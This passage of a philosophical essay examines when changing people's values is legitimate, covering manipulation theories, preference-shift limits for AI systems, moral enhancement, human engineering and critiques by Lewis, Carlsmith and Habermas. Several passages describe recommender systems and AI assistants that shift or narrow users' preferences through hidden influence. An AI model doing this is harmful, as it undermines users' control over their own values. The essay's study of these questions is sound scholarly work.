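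This reply succeeds if the machine's purpose is to protect what people value today, because it then has a reason to stop the series. But Dearnaley imagines a machine that serves whoever is alive at the time, much like the real-time objective that Carroll and colleagues describe. At the fiftieth step, it serves people who are satisfied with the first forty-nine steps and want another. It can foresee where this leads but has no reason to prevent it. Dearnaley concedes that the problem is probably soluble if designers think about it beforehand, so his argument and the objection disagree less than they seem to.

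### Fixed limits and ideal judges

One remedy is to set limits before the series begins. In the toy model, a rule could forbid anyone to turn more than 30 degrees from the original values, which would keep similarity from falling below 0.866 and prevent the nine-step loss. But a strict limit is also a mild form of lock-in. If the best values lay 50 degrees away, this rule would keep everyone at least 20 degrees short of them.

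Dearnaley wonders whether designers could make permanent a few abstract features of human life that later people would always endorse on reflection. The most promising candidate may be the ability to question one's values and undo a change, which the last men had lost. Designers could protect this ability without knowing in advance which values are correct. But later people might sincerely want to be rid of doubt, and they never agreed to be limited in this way.

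In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a different standard called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this standard, a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act where these predicted wishes agree. We could also judge a series of value changes by asking whether idealised versions of the people at the start would approve of the values at the end. This is better than asking the actual people at the start, because a slave owner who fully understood the lives of the people he enslaved might have welcomed abolition.

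But idealisation may have several endpoints. Ammann's child who hates violence could grow into a pacifist or a defender of a strong state, and it isn't obvious that more knowledge would lead both to the same view. The outcome might depend on which books she read first or who she argued with. In the toy model, suppose that one course of reflection turns her values 40 degrees to the left and another 40 degrees to the right. Each result has a similarity of 0.77 to her original values but only 0.17 to the other result, and she would have approved of every step on either path.

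Yudkowsky's proposal allows for disagreement by acting only where the predicted wishes agree, so the system has little guidance if they agree on little. If its designers choose one method of idealising people in order to get an answer, they partly determine that answer. And a person who knows vastly more, thinks much faster and has lived through things that no human has lived through may herself have undergone a transformative experience. The woman deciding whether to become a vampire might therefore have the same reason to doubt her ideal adviser as she has to doubt the vampires.

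## Legitimate and illegitimate ways of changing values

Idealised versions of a person may disagree about what she should come to value, but we can still assess how her values are changing. Similarly, voters who disagree about who should have won an election can agree that nobody stuffed the ballot boxes. Ammann has political procedures like elections in mind when she calls some value changes legitimate, whatever values result. She prefers to ask whether a change is legitimate rather than whether it is good, because changing a person's values also changes the standard that person would use to judge them.

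A legitimate change in values can still be bad. For example, a boy who works at becoming a merciless gangster may be fully in control of how his values change.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a jazz concert, but his friend adores the music and he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, offers one video after another about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reads books about jazz and goes to concerts.

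Since all three end up loving the same music, anything wrong with Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann judges such a change by how far the person directs it herself, and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel does well by both criteria because he set out to learn and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but after that the cult exploited her psychological weaknesses to keep her from controlling the change.

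Ammann concludes that the change in Finley's taste is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either. The company that runs the site cares more about revenue than about broadening anyone's tastes, and such sites can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think.

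Whether a person can stop a change in their values seems to matter more than whether they started it. If a colleague drags someone along to a jazz club and she goes back because she enjoyed it, she did not direct the change at first, but there is nothing wrong with it. A commercial motive is not enough to make a change illegitimate either, since record shops have always played records to sell them. Finley's case is much like the record shop if Finley could easily have closed the app, but closer to the cult if the app had learned exactly when Finley was too tired to close it.

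### Children, irreversible choices and luck

Ammann calls her test a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education. Small children are a problem for the test because they don't direct their upbringing and can't stop it. Much of that upbringing is also meant to change what they want. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, and that many people today expect institutions to develop values such as fairness and tolerance.

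Parents can't avoid influencing their children's values, but this does not excuse every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares a similar excuse to that of a man who bumps a rival for a job out of the door of a crowded train and says he was bound to bump into people anyway.

The test makes more sense when applied to a whole childhood than to each parental decision. Parents may have most of the control at first if they gradually give it to the child, as in the ordinary upbringing that left Ann able to question her values. But the revised test is no longer entirely neutral about results, because it requires the child to end up able to revise her values. A community that regards doubt as a sin would say that the test favours other people's values over its own.

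Irreversible choices raise a different difficulty. One of Ammann's critics imagines a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might sensibly decide to cross it, and might also sensibly choose a change in her values that she can't interrupt. The critic suggests that such a change is acceptable if she approves of it now and would still approve if she were wiser and better informed. Ammann finds the example somewhat compelling, but she doubts that a person has only one possible wiser self, or that anyone could find out what that self would accept.

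Many such cases do not require an appeal to an ideal self, because the person can exercise control before the change begins. If the woman considering the vampire's bite has months to think and can refuse until the last moment, and she uses that time, she has all the control that the bite allows. It seems reasonable to demand more thought beforehand when the change cannot be corrected afterwards, much as surgeons take more care over consent to an amputation than to a blood test.

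Some value changes are welcome even though nobody asked for them. Suppose a stroke turns a bitter man kind, and both he and his family are delighted. He didn't direct the change and couldn't have stopped it, but it would be odd to call it illegitimate, because nobody brought it about. Ammann doesn't claim that every value change is either legitimate or illegitimate. But if the man's daughter had bribed a surgeon to produce the same effect during a hernia operation, she would have wronged him, even though it made him kinder.

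Ammann applies the same reasoning to a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Her standard forbids pressing it unless people could back out. She accepts that the standard will sometimes rule out good changes, but fears that giving it up would risk much worse. Following the standard could mean allowing a war that the button would prevent, and many people would press it in that case. They could still agree that this was an illegitimate way of changing people, but say that the emergency justified it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a man manipulates a friend so that she will not go back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better.

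### Preventing legitimate change

Ammann argues that blocking a legitimate value change can also be wrong. If a government arbitrarily kept Daniel and people like him from exploring music they didn't yet understand, it would take away both their freedom from other people's arbitrary power and their freedom to shape their own lives. She also adapts Mill's argument for free speech to argue that people have often been mistaken about what is right or worthwhile, so they should live by their best current understanding but protect their ability to change their minds.

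Another critic objects that the values people hold for their own sake are the ones they don't want to change, so preventing such changes would do them a favour. But this critic admits that people are confused about what those values are and need to work them out. While they do, they must be free to revise their answers, so even on the critic's view it would be wrong to stop them.

Values can also get stuck without anyone forbidding anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value collapse", which can happen when people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. For example, a university may want its students to become wise and curious, and measure their progress with grades. Grades are useful because they let people compare history students with physics students, but they also direct attention to whatever they measure. Teachers and students then notice curiosity less, so they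 have fewer chances to realise that grades don't measure it.

Ammann expects AI systems to make this worse. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that she wants something the advertisement didn't mention. Software that sorts the applications by the advertised criteria will rank that candidate low, and the manager will never realise this. In another example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it recommends only hobbies that suit the values he already has, he is less likely to discover new values.

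George is free to look elsewhere, so his assistant does not wrong him in the way a censor would. The worry is more serious when every employer uses the same software, or when people get nearly all their suggestions from one source.

### What makes influence manipulative

Ammann's explanation of what is wrong in Elsa's case relies on the idea of manipulation, which philosophers have found hard to define. Most agree that it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them.

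The textbook example of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. (Real subliminal advertisements almost certainly work much less well than this.) If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation altogether, the definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their victims do think about what to do. If it means influencing someone by anything other than a reason, the definition covers too much, including a frightening picture on a cigarette packet that tells smokers nothing new, and even wearing a good suit to a job interview.

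On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention that dwells on something that matters little to the decision. This describes Iago, who makes Othello jealous without cause, but not a teenager who nags her father for a phone until he gives in, since the father may have no false beliefs about the phone or his daughter.

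Robert Noggle, who has long defended a version of the trickery view, tried in 2025 to extend it to nagging. His Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, the father's mistake is to act against his own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. This seems false of some cases. A father who decides that buying the phone is better than enduring another month of nagging may be acting on his best judgement, but his daughter has still manipulated him.

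*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision. People usually persuade or coerce openly, whereas someone who discovers she has been manipulated feels "played". On this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level because people take what they see first may be, though the health benefits might justify it.

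Their definition is useful for thinking about digital technology. A company that collects enough data can find out when a particular person is vulnerable and adjust what she sees at that moment. According to documents that an Australian newspaper published in 2017, Facebook claimed to be able to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. The company said it had never used this to target advertisements but didn't deny that it could.

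Nagging is again a problem, because people nag openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that open tempting and guilt-tripping are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. That may be true of some guilt trips, but a nagging teenager isn't trying to hide anything. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks that counterexamples have seriously weakened the theories based on hidden influence and on bypassing reason, and he also rejects the trickery view. He proposes that manipulators don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason to comply. This fits Finley's recommender system rather well. Its designers needn't intend to trick anyone. They may just not care whether the videos that keep people watching also show them what is good about jazz.

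### An honest persuader nobody can resist

Now suppose that a woman called Rosa, who is indifferent to jazz, meets a persuader called Leo. He tells her that he intends to make her love jazz and explains exactly how he will do it. Everything he says is true, and nobody who has heard him out has ever failed to come round. (None of the chatbots that have shifted people's moral judgements in experiments was anywhere near this good.)

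On the account of Susser and colleagues, Leo is not manipulating Rosa, because he hides nothing from her. They think that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account when she decides. But Rosa's knowledge doesn't help her, since Leo will succeed anyway. If openness matters because it lets people resist, it doesn't matter in Rosa's case, because she can't resist.

On Noggle's Mistake Account, Leo manipulates Rosa only if he gets her to make a mistake. He could do this without lying, by dwelling on true but trivial facts until she gives them too much weight. But if he presents everything in proportion, it is hard to say what her mistake would be. Loving jazz isn't a false belief, and it is no more wrong than being indifferent to jazz. The account works best where there is a standard of error, and many basic preferences may not have one.

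Whether Leo bypasses Rosa's reason depends on why she can't resist his persuasion. A mathematician who follows a valid proof can't help believing the theorem, and whoever showed it to her has done nothing wrong. Leo may be doing the same thing, if he points out qualities in the music that anyone who noticed them would love. But he may succeed because of the rhythm of his voice. We could test this by asking him to make Rosa hate jazz instead. If he could do that just as easily, still without saying anything false, the merits of jazz have little to do with his success.

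Ammann's test raises a different worry, that Rosa can't stop the change once Leo has begun. If he warns her and she chooses to listen, she is like the woman who agrees to the bite, but she has no such choice if he starts talking to her on a long flight. Leo can therefore fail the test without manipulating anybody. The test also needs some qualification, because the mathematician can't stop the proof from convincing her either, and being unable to resist a good reason seems a poor ground for complaint.

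### Acting on the brain and acting through words

Many people would find it worse if Leo used a drug. The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish direct interventions, which change the brain without passing through the person's thoughts and perceptions, from indirect ones such as speech. They argue that because direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, they leave her with mental states that she controls less and that reflect less of who she is.

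Levy disagrees. According to his parity principle, the means of changing a mind, whether one's own or someone else's, makes no moral difference by itself; the effects on the person matter. He replies to Bublitz and Merkel that indirect influences can destroy a person's control just as much and be just as alien to the person, while some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that, for now, indirect influences threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction between them isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

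Levy has also defended parity by appealing to the extended mind thesis, the idea that a notebook or a phone can literally be part of someone's mind. If that is right, tampering with someone's phone can be tampering with their mind. *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* concludes that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the principle that depends on this thesis and substantially modifies a weaker one. But parity doesn't have to rest on such a contentious thesis, because we can test it on cases.

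Whether an intervention acts directly on the brain does not determine whether it is acceptable. Mr. B.'s electrodes acted directly on his brain, and his doctors did nothing wrong. The doctors of the manic Parkinson's patient also acted directly on his brain when they adjusted the current, which restored his judgement. Elsa would still have a serious complaint if her cult had left out the drugs and influenced her indirectly, through exhaustion, isolation and chanting.

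These cases also differ in other ways, such as consent. For a fairer comparison, suppose one nurse makes Vera fond of her sealed room by drugging her tea, and another does it by playing a soothing tune whenever Vera looks at the wall. Neither nurse asks first, Vera notices neither method, and both work equally well. It is hard to see why the tea is worse. But if a third nurse truthfully tells Vera what is good about the room, Vera can disagree. Bublitz and Merkel are right that this kind of control matters, but indirect means can bypass it just as direct ones can, since the tune gives Vera as little to argue with as the drug does.

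Some recent defences of a right over one's own mind draw the line elsewhere. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that people have a right against some interventions that change their minds through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. The clearest violation is drugging someone without consent. He also includes subliminal images and some forms of conditioning, such as loot boxes in computer games, which reward players at random. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right to form one's attitudes in the light of reasons, which protects people against all nonrational interventions. That broader right is hard to reconcile with the frightening cigarette packet and the good suit, which seem to be acceptable nonrational influences. Douglas avoids this problem by limiting his right to some interventions, but he then has to explain which ones it covers.

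A preference for acting through words can also mislead people about politics. People whom an app prompts to be kind all day are not obviously freer than people who have agreed to take a pill to make them kinder. In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher compares technologies that change how the brain handles moral information with ones that use outside cues to push people towards good behaviour. He thinks the first kind may be politically preferable.

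### Limits on how far a system may shift preferences

An engineer who accepted all this would still have trouble building it into a machine, because she can't watch every conversation and judge whether it gave someone a reason. Kanwal and Tran propose a cruder safeguard, which is to limit how much a system may shift people's preferences and how quickly. They compare a person's preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline. The gap at time t is

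Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time t, π is the way the system behaves, and π₀ is the baseline. E is an average over the ways things might go, and d is a measure of distance. The system must then obey two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

The first sets a total budget, B, for the whole period up to time T. The second caps the gap at any one time.

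Suppose a man's appetite for long books is 6 out of 10 and would stay there without a video app. With the app, it falls to 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 over four weeks. The weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the budget B is 6 and the cap δ is 1.5, the app stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the fourth week.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it doesn't. If the man's appetite dropped to 4.5 in the first week and stayed there, the gap would be 1.5 every week and the total would be 6, so the app would stay within both limits despite the sudden drop. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each week's gap with the one before. The budget also counts a lasting change again every week, so even a permanent shift of 0.1 would exceed it in the sixty-first week.

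Comparing averages can also miss large changes. Suppose an app is equally likely to turn a political moderate into a zealot of the left or of the right. On average his politics stay the same, so the gap is zero. This is easy to fix by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

Choosing the distance measure is harder. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. A sensible measure would presumably count a change in someone's values for more than a new craving for crisps, but they leave open how to weigh the layers. Preferences also can't be observed directly, so the engineer may have to compare people's choices instead. As with the box of chocolates, she can't tell from the choices alone whether an app changed what a man wants or only what he believes.

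Above all, the limits depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If an AI tutor gets a girl to love chess, the gap between her preferences and the baseline is large if the baseline is no teaching, but may be zero if it is a good human teacher. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's preferences are already heading somewhere harmful, as in addiction. A company that could choose its own baseline might pick its rival's app, and then an equally bad app would count as having no influence.

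An advantage of comparing people with how they would have turned out anyway is that the measure can detect when a system blocks change as well as when it causes it. If George would have discovered pottery by himself but his assistant keeps steering him back to chess, the gap grows although George stays the same. But the measure can't distinguish Daniel from Elsa, because both moved the same distance. Kanwal and Tran add separate requirements, for instance that a system should not make people's factual errors worse and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. These would rule out some of what a cult does.

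Nobody can observe the baseline for a particular person, since she either used the system or she didn't. Researchers can estimate it for a group by randomly withholding the system from some people, as they do in trials of chatbots. They could not do this with a tutor that every child in the country had used since age four.

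## Should people be changed to fit the future?

A tutor that every child in a country used could change what a whole generation wants. So could a widely prescribed drug, or a fashion in choosing embryos. Some writers want people to make changes on this scale deliberately, because they think that human beings as they are will not cope with what is coming. Their proposals differ a great deal, but they all rely on something like this argument:

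1. A certain future is coming, or is worth bringing about.
2. People as they are would fare badly in that future, or would endanger it.
3. It is easier to change people than to change the future.
4. The changed people would be better off, or would at least be acceptable successors.
5. So we should change people.

| Version | The expected future | The trouble with people as they are | The proposed change |
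|---|---|---|---|
| Moral enhancement | Technology that could ruin the planet | They care too little about strangers and later generations | More altruism and a stronger sense of justice |
| Engineering people for the climate | A world that must cut its emissions | They are large and like beef | Smaller bodies and a distaste for red meat |
| Redesigned minds | Machines do all the necessary work | They would be bored or lack a purpose | Minds that stay interested and content |
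| Merging with machines | Machines think better than people | They would lose their jobs and their influence | Brains connected to computers |

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because a change can have good results and still come about in an unacceptable way. The nurse who drugged Vera's tea could use the same argument. Vera will spend her life in the room, she would hate it, nobody can open the door, and the drug will make her happy. Anyone who accepts all this and still objects to the nurse must think the argument also needs the premise that there is a legitimate way to make the change.

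### Kinder people for dangerous technology

In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) summarise an argument from their book *Unfit for the Future*. For most of history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Evolution gave them strong sympathy for family and friends but little for strangers, and made them care more about next week than next century. Their sympathy also does not grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. Technology now lets people harm others all over the world for centuries to come. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people should use technology on human nature too, to "change it to fit in with these altered circumstances".

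Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that the danger is greater because harming people is easier than helping them. Anyone with a car could kill several people on the way to work, but few drivers get the chance to save as many. A living body depends on many conditions, and an attacker has to remove only one, while a rescuer has to keep them all in place. Technology increases our power both to harm and to help, but the power to harm remains greater. For example, Australian scientists accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and their study appeared on the internet. Terrorists might use such knowledge to make a smallpox virus that kills nearly everyone it infects, rather than about 30 per cent.

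Besides ordinary moral education, Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look for drugs, brain interventions or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Nobody has found a good one yet. The hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting and generous, but perhaps only towards their own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of another race.

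The weakest premise is that changing people could feasibly remove the danger. Suppose a million people could build a terrible weapon, and on average one of them would use it in the next ten years. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose 90 per cent of them take a drug that makes them too kind to attack anyone. If would-be attackers are as likely to take it as everyone else, the chance falls to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10 per cent. But people who want to kill millions are unlikely to volunteer for the drug, and if they all refuse, the chance remains about 63 per cent.

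*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes threats that come from apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, from deliberately destructive ones. Moral enhancement could do more about threats that come from apathy. A government can cut emissions if most of its citizens support it, even if some don't. But Alexander Andersson, then a philosophy student, objects in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* (2014) that the failings that make moral enhancement look desirable would also stop it from working. On this view, people who won't give up a cheap flight to help strangers seem unlikely to take a drug to help them.

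A related difficulty, which Persson and Savulescu call the bootstrapping problem, is that morally imperfect people would have to develop and use moral enhancement, and might misuse it. They reply that doing nothing is also very risky, and that the technique should become safer as the people using it become better. Their reply is more convincing if people are weak-willed than if they are indifferent, because someone who doesn't care about strangers sees no need to change, whereas someone who keeps failing to be as generous as they want to be has a reason to take a drug that would help.

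The philosopher John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of better thinking. Persson and Savulescu agree that people need to reason about whom to help and what justice requires, but they point out that reasoning with psychopaths does not make them care more. Harris also fears that the treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that if we can be free even when causes fully determine our actions, an enhanced person is as free as a naturally good one, who also finds cruelty unthinkable. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our actions, then no treatment could fully determine them while we remain free.

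This deals with free will reasonably well, but it does not show that the treatment would be acceptable. Beth acts freely when she stays up late writing philosophy, but the dean still had no right to give her that ambition. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) continues the dispute by asking whether something could count as moral enhancement if it denied people the chance to choose to try to be good.

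### Smaller people and less beef

*Human Engineering and Climate Change* (Liao, Sandberg and Roache, 2012) suggests ways to change people in response to a warming climate. Parents could select embryos that will grow into shorter adults, or give children hormones that stop their growth early. People could wear a patch that makes them intolerant to red meat, as some people are to milk. Drugs might make people more cooperative, and improving people's cognitive abilities might lower birth rates. All of these changes would be voluntary, perhaps encouraged with tax breaks or free health care. Liao, Sandberg and Roache claim only that such ideas deserve consideration alongside others.

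Their figures for height come from simple geometry. A body's weight increases roughly with the cube of its height, so if the average American man shrank from 176 to 161 centimetres, his weight would fall to

(161 / 176)³ ≈ 0.77

of what it was. Liao and colleagues put the reduction at 23 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women, and estimate that their bodies would need 15 and 18 per cent less energy. Smaller people would also need less cloth and wear out their carpets more slowly.

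It is doubtful that making people smaller would be easier than changing how they get their energy. If food caused a quarter of emissions, and smaller people ate less in proportion to their bodies' needs, the reduction in food emissions would lower the total by only about 4 per cent. The full reduction would take most of a century, because it would not be reached until the last tall people had died. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that emissions must fall by at least 70 per cent. *On the limited appeal of human engineering* (2014) adds that every method of reducing height seems to have highly undesirable consequences. Sandberg later acknowledged that the methods were too weak, indirect and slow to fix climate change by themselves.

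Liao and colleagues respond to worries about safety by arguing that their proposed biomedical changes to people are less risky than geoengineering, such as putting mirrors in space to reflect sunlight. Clinics already test embryos, and governments already add fluoride to drinking water. But the comparison with geoengineering will not persuade someone who prefers wind farms to both proposals. Much of their case depends on the assumption that behaviour change, taxes and emissions trading will not be enough.

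The meat patch is easier to defend. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that eating 21 to 24 per cent less red meat would cut greenhouse gas emissions as much as producing all food locally. Many people also want to give up beef but lack the willpower. A patch would help them act on a value they already have, as a nicotine patch helps a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes. The meat patch might be justified even without climate change, since it could improve their health and fewer cows would be killed.

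### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines can do everything that needs doing better than people can, so nobody has to work. Many hobbies also lose their point, because a pill can replace exercise and a machine can choose better curtains. Bostrom asks what would then give people a purpose. They could also control their own minds, so anyone who felt bored could replace the boredom with fascination.

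Bostrom explores the idea of changing people to fit the future but does not advocate it. But if people would be miserable in a world without work, and could redesign their minds to enjoy such a world, there is an obvious argument that they should.

The weakest premise in the case for changing people to fit the future is that the changed people would be better off. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. A drug could make anyone enjoy this without feeling bored, but counting grass would be no more interesting than before. Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. Hedonists can ignore this distinction, but everyone else has to worry that such a drug would turn people into Nietzsche's "last men", who are content but aspire to nothing.

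A less crude redesign might make people more responsive to things that deserve their attention, so that they got more out of mathematics or each other's company. Their pleasure would then be a response to something of value, although we would have to decide what has value before designing the drug. People might also need less redesigning than the argument assumes. Two friends can agree to climb a mountain without help, and a widow may want to tend her husband's grave herself. Machines cannot do these things for them, because it matters who does them. A society rich enough to redesign its citizens' minds could presumably also afford to leave some tasks unautomated.

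### Keeping pace with machines

Some technologists expect people to merge with the machines that may surpass them. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need a much closer connection with computers to stay relevant as AI improves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay called *The Merge* that merging was probably the best outcome available. He thought people and machines were likely to come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, so they should be on one team.

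Even if AI does overtake people, it is unclear that merging would let them keep up. Suppose that a worker's implanted computer is a thousand times as fast as her brain, and that a tenth of each job still has to go through her brain. A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives her total gain in speed:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9.

She works at about ten times her old speed, while a computer without a brain attached works at a thousand times her old speed. To reach even half the computer's speed, she could do only about a thousandth of the job herself, and it would then be a stretch to say that she is keeping pace.

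Her role could instead be to choose the goals, which takes less time. But she could also do that with a computer on her desk. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that technology inside the body is difficult to integrate with human biology, a problem external devices avoid. If the worker can control a closely connected machine by thinking, the machine, or the company that maintains it, may also be able to influence what she wants.

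### Lewis on the people who would decide

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that "man's power over nature" always means the power of some people over others. People who own aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to carry others or can bomb them. Each generation also shapes the next, though the next can rebel. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly what it pleased, through breeding and perfect psychology, everyone born later would be under its power. Within that generation, a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would probably make the decisions.

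Parents and teachers have always tried to form children's values, but Lewis thought that they were bound by the same moral law as the children. He called this law the Tao and believed that every civilisation had recognised it. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country, and believes it, is passing on what he takes to be true. If he doesn't believe it and merely finds brave sons useful, he treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. The conditioners would all treat people this way, since they would regard conscience as something they manufacture. Duty could not guide their choices, because they would also be choosing whether people should have a sense of duty. Lewis concluded that they could only follow their strongest impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather, and that nature would therefore rule both them and the people they conditioned.

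In an essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects much of this argument. He observes that Lewis gives no reason to believe in an objective moral law and only warns that its absence would be terrible. The argument is also too broad. If shaping another person's values is tyranny unless an objective law authorises it, and there is no such law, then every parent who teaches a child to share is a tyrant. Small children are partly clay, as Carlsmith puts it, and someone has to shape some of their values.

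Carlsmith also argues that the conditioners would have a basis for choosing. If they asked whether to make their descendants love cruelty, they could answer that they care about kindness and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they are using their present values to decide which values to create. But people often do this when they think about their own characters, and it is hard to see what else they could use. Believing in the Tao would not be enough to make the conditioners' actions right. Even a man who knew the moral truth would do wrong by holding people down and rewiring their brains until they agreed with him.

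Carlsmith also replies that creating a new person with certain values differs from changing the values of someone who already exists. Suppose he can create either a person who loves joy or one who cares only about paperclips, and he chooses the first. He has not altered an existing person's brain without permission. The new person is not a slave either, since she can think as long as she likes and do what she chooses. She has the same brain and opportunities she would have had if chance had produced her.

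This is right about her freedom, but it does not answer Lewis's worry about power. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Every copy is glad to exist, and the dictator has brainwashed nobody, yet he has taken the future from everyone else. Even if a whole generation voted on the change, its members would be a tiny fraction of the people who had to live with the result. This part of Lewis's argument does not depend on the Tao, and it is a good reason to avoid changes that later people cannot undo. Carlsmith agrees that the present generation is not ready to make irrevocable choices of this kind, though he does not think that leaving the matter to chance is better in principle. Natural selection also shapes people without their consent, and it produced parasitic wasps, whose larvae eat their hosts alive.

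Carlsmith's essay is mainly about AI, whose developers already choose values for the minds they build. He argues that current training repeatedly adjusts a system that may have acquired values along the way, rather than creating a mind from scratch, as developers sometimes say. If such a system has interests that matter morally, adjusting it could be more like brainwashing than like having a child.

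### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Suppose a girl called Maya learns that her parents had her genes altered to make her musical. Habermas thought she might then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, because somebody else's intentions would be part of her body. He also thought she could not have an equal relationship with the people who designed her, since she could never design them in return. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, because we can presume the child would agree.

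Defenders of enhancement reply that education already shapes people without their consent. Persson and Savulescu note that raising a child always involves a great deal of coercion. They think moral enhancement could be justified in the same way and would probably work best on children. Habermas sees a difference between upbringing and genetic enhancement, because a teenager can argue with her parents about their expectations and may eventually reject what they taught her, but she cannot argue with a gene.

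The contrast between genetic design and upbringing is weaker than it looks. Maya can refuse to play the piano whatever her genes, and a child who grew up speaking Finnish cannot choose to stop being a native speaker. Either method can leave a child a lot of freedom to go her own way or very little, and that freedom is what matters. Habermas is most convincing about parents with a narrow plan for their child, and much less so about general abilities such as a good memory. Maya would find it unpleasant to learn that her parents had designed her to be a concert pianist, but it would also be unpleasant to learn that they had her so that somebody could take over the family hotel.

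His exception for presumed consent does little to justify moral enhancement. A child whose parents have made her unusually altruistic will probably approve, because altruistic people value altruism, but the treatment would have produced that approval, as in Rawls's example of the psychiatrist.

Choosing an embryo is also different from altering one. If Maya's parents had picked her from several embryos because she would be short, she could not complain that they had made her shorter than she would have been, because otherwise somebody else would have been born instead of her. She could make that complaint if they gave her hormones at the age of eight. Liao and colleagues make the related point that selection modifies nobody. But parents can still choose badly. If they deliberately selected an embryo that would grow into a miserable adult, few people would excuse them because she would not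 otherwise have existed.

### Agar and Cohen on what people would lose

Agar would object to the more extreme changes even if they were voluntary and nobody had too much power. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguishes the external results of an activity from the goods internal to it. The external result of a marathon is that the runner has moved 42 kilometres, which she could also have done by bus. The internal goods include pacing herself and carrying on when her legs hurt. A runner with new legs and lungs who finished in five minutes would get an impressive result but lose most of what made the race worth running. She would probably not miss it, because human marathons would seem trivial to her. Agar does not oppose moderate enhancement, but he thinks that much of what people value depends on abilities within a roughly human range, and that radically enhanced people would lose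 touch with it.

One might reply that an ape could have used the same argument against becoming human. Agar can accept that the ape would have had a reason to stay an ape, even though people are glad that its descendants became human. So his argument gives people a reason not to transform themselves, but it does not show that the transformed people would have worse lives.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general view, that people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. A woman who loves her old dog would not swap him for a puppy, even if she knew she would come to love the puppy more. Cohen thought that someone who would always make such swaps cares about the amount of value in the world rather than the valuable things themselves. He did not think this gave people a reason to preserve injustice.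 On his view, a human way of life, with its friendships, jokes and crafts, has a claim to survive even if some possible alternative would be better.

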